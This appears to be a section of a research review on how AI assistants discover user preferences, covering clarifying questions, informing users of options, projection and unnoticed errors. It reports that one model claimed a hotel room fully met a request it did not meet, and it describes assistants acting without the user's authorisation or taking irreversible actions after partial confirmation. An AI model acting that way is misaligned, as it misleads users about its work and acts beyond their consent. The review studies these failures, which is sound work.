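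None of the models in the first experiment, including Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3.5-27B, asked a question unprompted. In the reported results, which are mostly for those two, the models correctly identified all the person's goals in 1% to 52% of problems, depending on the type of puzzle and the prompt. The prompts asked directly for the goals, which gave the models little reason to ask anything. When the researchers told models to ask a simulated person questions first, results improved greatly for some types of puzzle.

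Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, reported success rates from 32% to 98%, depending on the task, the topic and the number of hidden preferences or other facts. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, which newer models have since replaced. In each turn, the assistant asked a simulated user one question and then gave an answer, which another model judged. The conversation ended as soon as an answer satisfied every preference. In tasks such as recommending restaurants, an assistant could therefore make up to ten attempts, which a real traveller would not allow.

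Their examples also show why the order of questions matters. In one, a user who avoids spicy food wanted restaurants in Mumbai. GPT-4o-mini started with broad questions and learned that the user avoids spicy food from its third question, while Qwen2.5-7B asked about regional dishes and festivals and learned it only from its fifth.

### Asking

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) contrasts AI systems with human assistants, who "naturally identify missing information and seek clarification". But professionals often don't ask. For example, clinicians asked about patients' concerns in only 36% of the recorded American visits. An AI assistant that seldom asks may be no worse than many professionals. But clinicians' and AI assistants' rates of asking aren't directly comparable, because a patient's concerns and an ambiguous computer task call for different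 questions.

Researchers have tested whether it helps for AI assistants to ask users questions, but only with simulated users or, in *AM-BENCH*, by estimating what the answers would achieve. Both methods suggest that asking can help considerably when the goal is unclear. *ACCORD* adds that simply prompting a model to consider asking isn't enough. None of these tests shows how many questions real users would put up with.

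An assistant also has to recognise when it doesn't know what the user wants. According to *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), leading models systematically fail to tell whether a user's stated preferences determine what to do. An assistant built on such a model may do something the user never authorised and present it as what she wanted.

An AI assistant can mishandle even stated preferences if it can't tell a requirement from a wish. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *First Things First*, describe a request for a hotel room that sleeps four and has one king-size bed, preferably with a balcony. No room met both requirements, but the model recommended one with two double beds and claimed that it fully met the request. Training improved results in their tests, whereas *ACCORD* found little benefit from prompting. The training result is direct evidence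 that AI can get better at handling priorities, but it concerns priorities that users have already stated.

### Informing before asking

If an assistant asks users what they want before telling them about their options, they may give a clear answer that they would soon abandon. The trials in elective surgery suggest that many patients would choose differently after learning about their options, and *ACCORD* tests a simple version of the same problem. A traveller who sees that one fare includes luggage discovers a preference that asking about her wishes would not have revealed. An assistant should therefore show the main options and how they differ before asking the user to choose.

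*ACCORD* shows that assistants often fail to do this, at least in shopping. But its simulated user is scripted to want the extra feature, so the benchmark can't show whether real people would make choices that suit them better if an AI assistant informed them first. The case for that rests on studies of patients and decision aids.

An assistant that selects the options can also influence the preference it is supposed to discover, as divorce lawyers did when they described the courts to their clients. A shopper who sees only expensive shoes with carbon-fibre plates may decide she wants the plates. Outsiders can inspect a decision aid for this bias, but an assistant is harder to check because it may present different information to every user.

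### Projecting

An AI assistant can't guess people's wishes from its own, as a doctor might, but it may apply its default answers to everyone. The most relevant study, *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), helped people create AI agents to represent their views on household energy. Most participants came to feel that their agent represented them well, but an independent check gave mixed results. The agents' answers were more decisive and more alike than people's. They matched people's answers better where most people agreed than where opinions differed.

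One would expect this from a professional who assumes that everyone wants what most people want. The study is therefore direct evidence, from real users, of something close to projection. But it covers only one subject, and the agents' defaults may partly reflect what most people think rather than a bias of the model.

Participants sometimes preferred the agent's answer to their own and occasionally changed their view to match it. Some may have found that the agent expressed their opinion better than they had. The agent's answer may have swayed others, as a lawyer's advice can sway clients. Researchers could reduce this problem by recording people's answers before showing them the agent's.

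The studies of doctors and relatives also suggest measuring how much of an assistant's accuracy comes from information about the individual, by comparing it with an assistant that always gives the most common answer and by calculating a kappa. The AI tests described here don't apply these measures to users' preferences.

### Learning of errors

Like professionals, AI assistants may make mistakes that nobody points out. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, analysed 100,000 English conversations between real users and ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. An AI model labelled 63% of them as containing a failure, and in 79% of these the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. In one common type, the "silent mismatch", the answer addresses a different goal from the user's but is plausible enough that the user doesn't object.

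The exact figures are less reliable than the general finding. A second model agreed with 94% of the labels on failures, but both models worked from the same summary of each conversation. When they read the transcripts separately, agreement fell to 86%. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message and so never responded to the answer. Among longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible.

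The old conversations came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the users' questions to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. These models failed much less often, but most of their failures were still invisible, which is hardly surprising because no user was there to react to the new answers.

A user's silence is more dangerous when the assistant can act. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) describes users who let an assistant's wrong inference stand, and assistants that take an irreversible action after the user confirms only one of several items. A user who doesn't object may not have noticed what the assistant assumed.

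Developers could adapt the routine check that Mulley and colleagues proposed for patients. Before acting, the assistant would record its guess about what the user wants. Researchers would then show a random sample of users the main alternatives and ask which they would have chosen. This should be easier than in a hospital, because the assistant can log every guess and reversible tasks, such as drafting an email, could be checked without harming anyone. The energy study did part of this by checking agents independently of users' impressions, but no known trial has used such checks to correct an AI assistant over time.

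Any prediction about whether the corrections would help therefore rests on weak studies of humans. In the small study by Druley and colleagues, the physicians seem to have learned from feedback mainly what most patients want. An assistant that learned from pooled corrections could improve in the same way and still fail users with unusual preferences, so developers would need to report its accuracy for those users separately.
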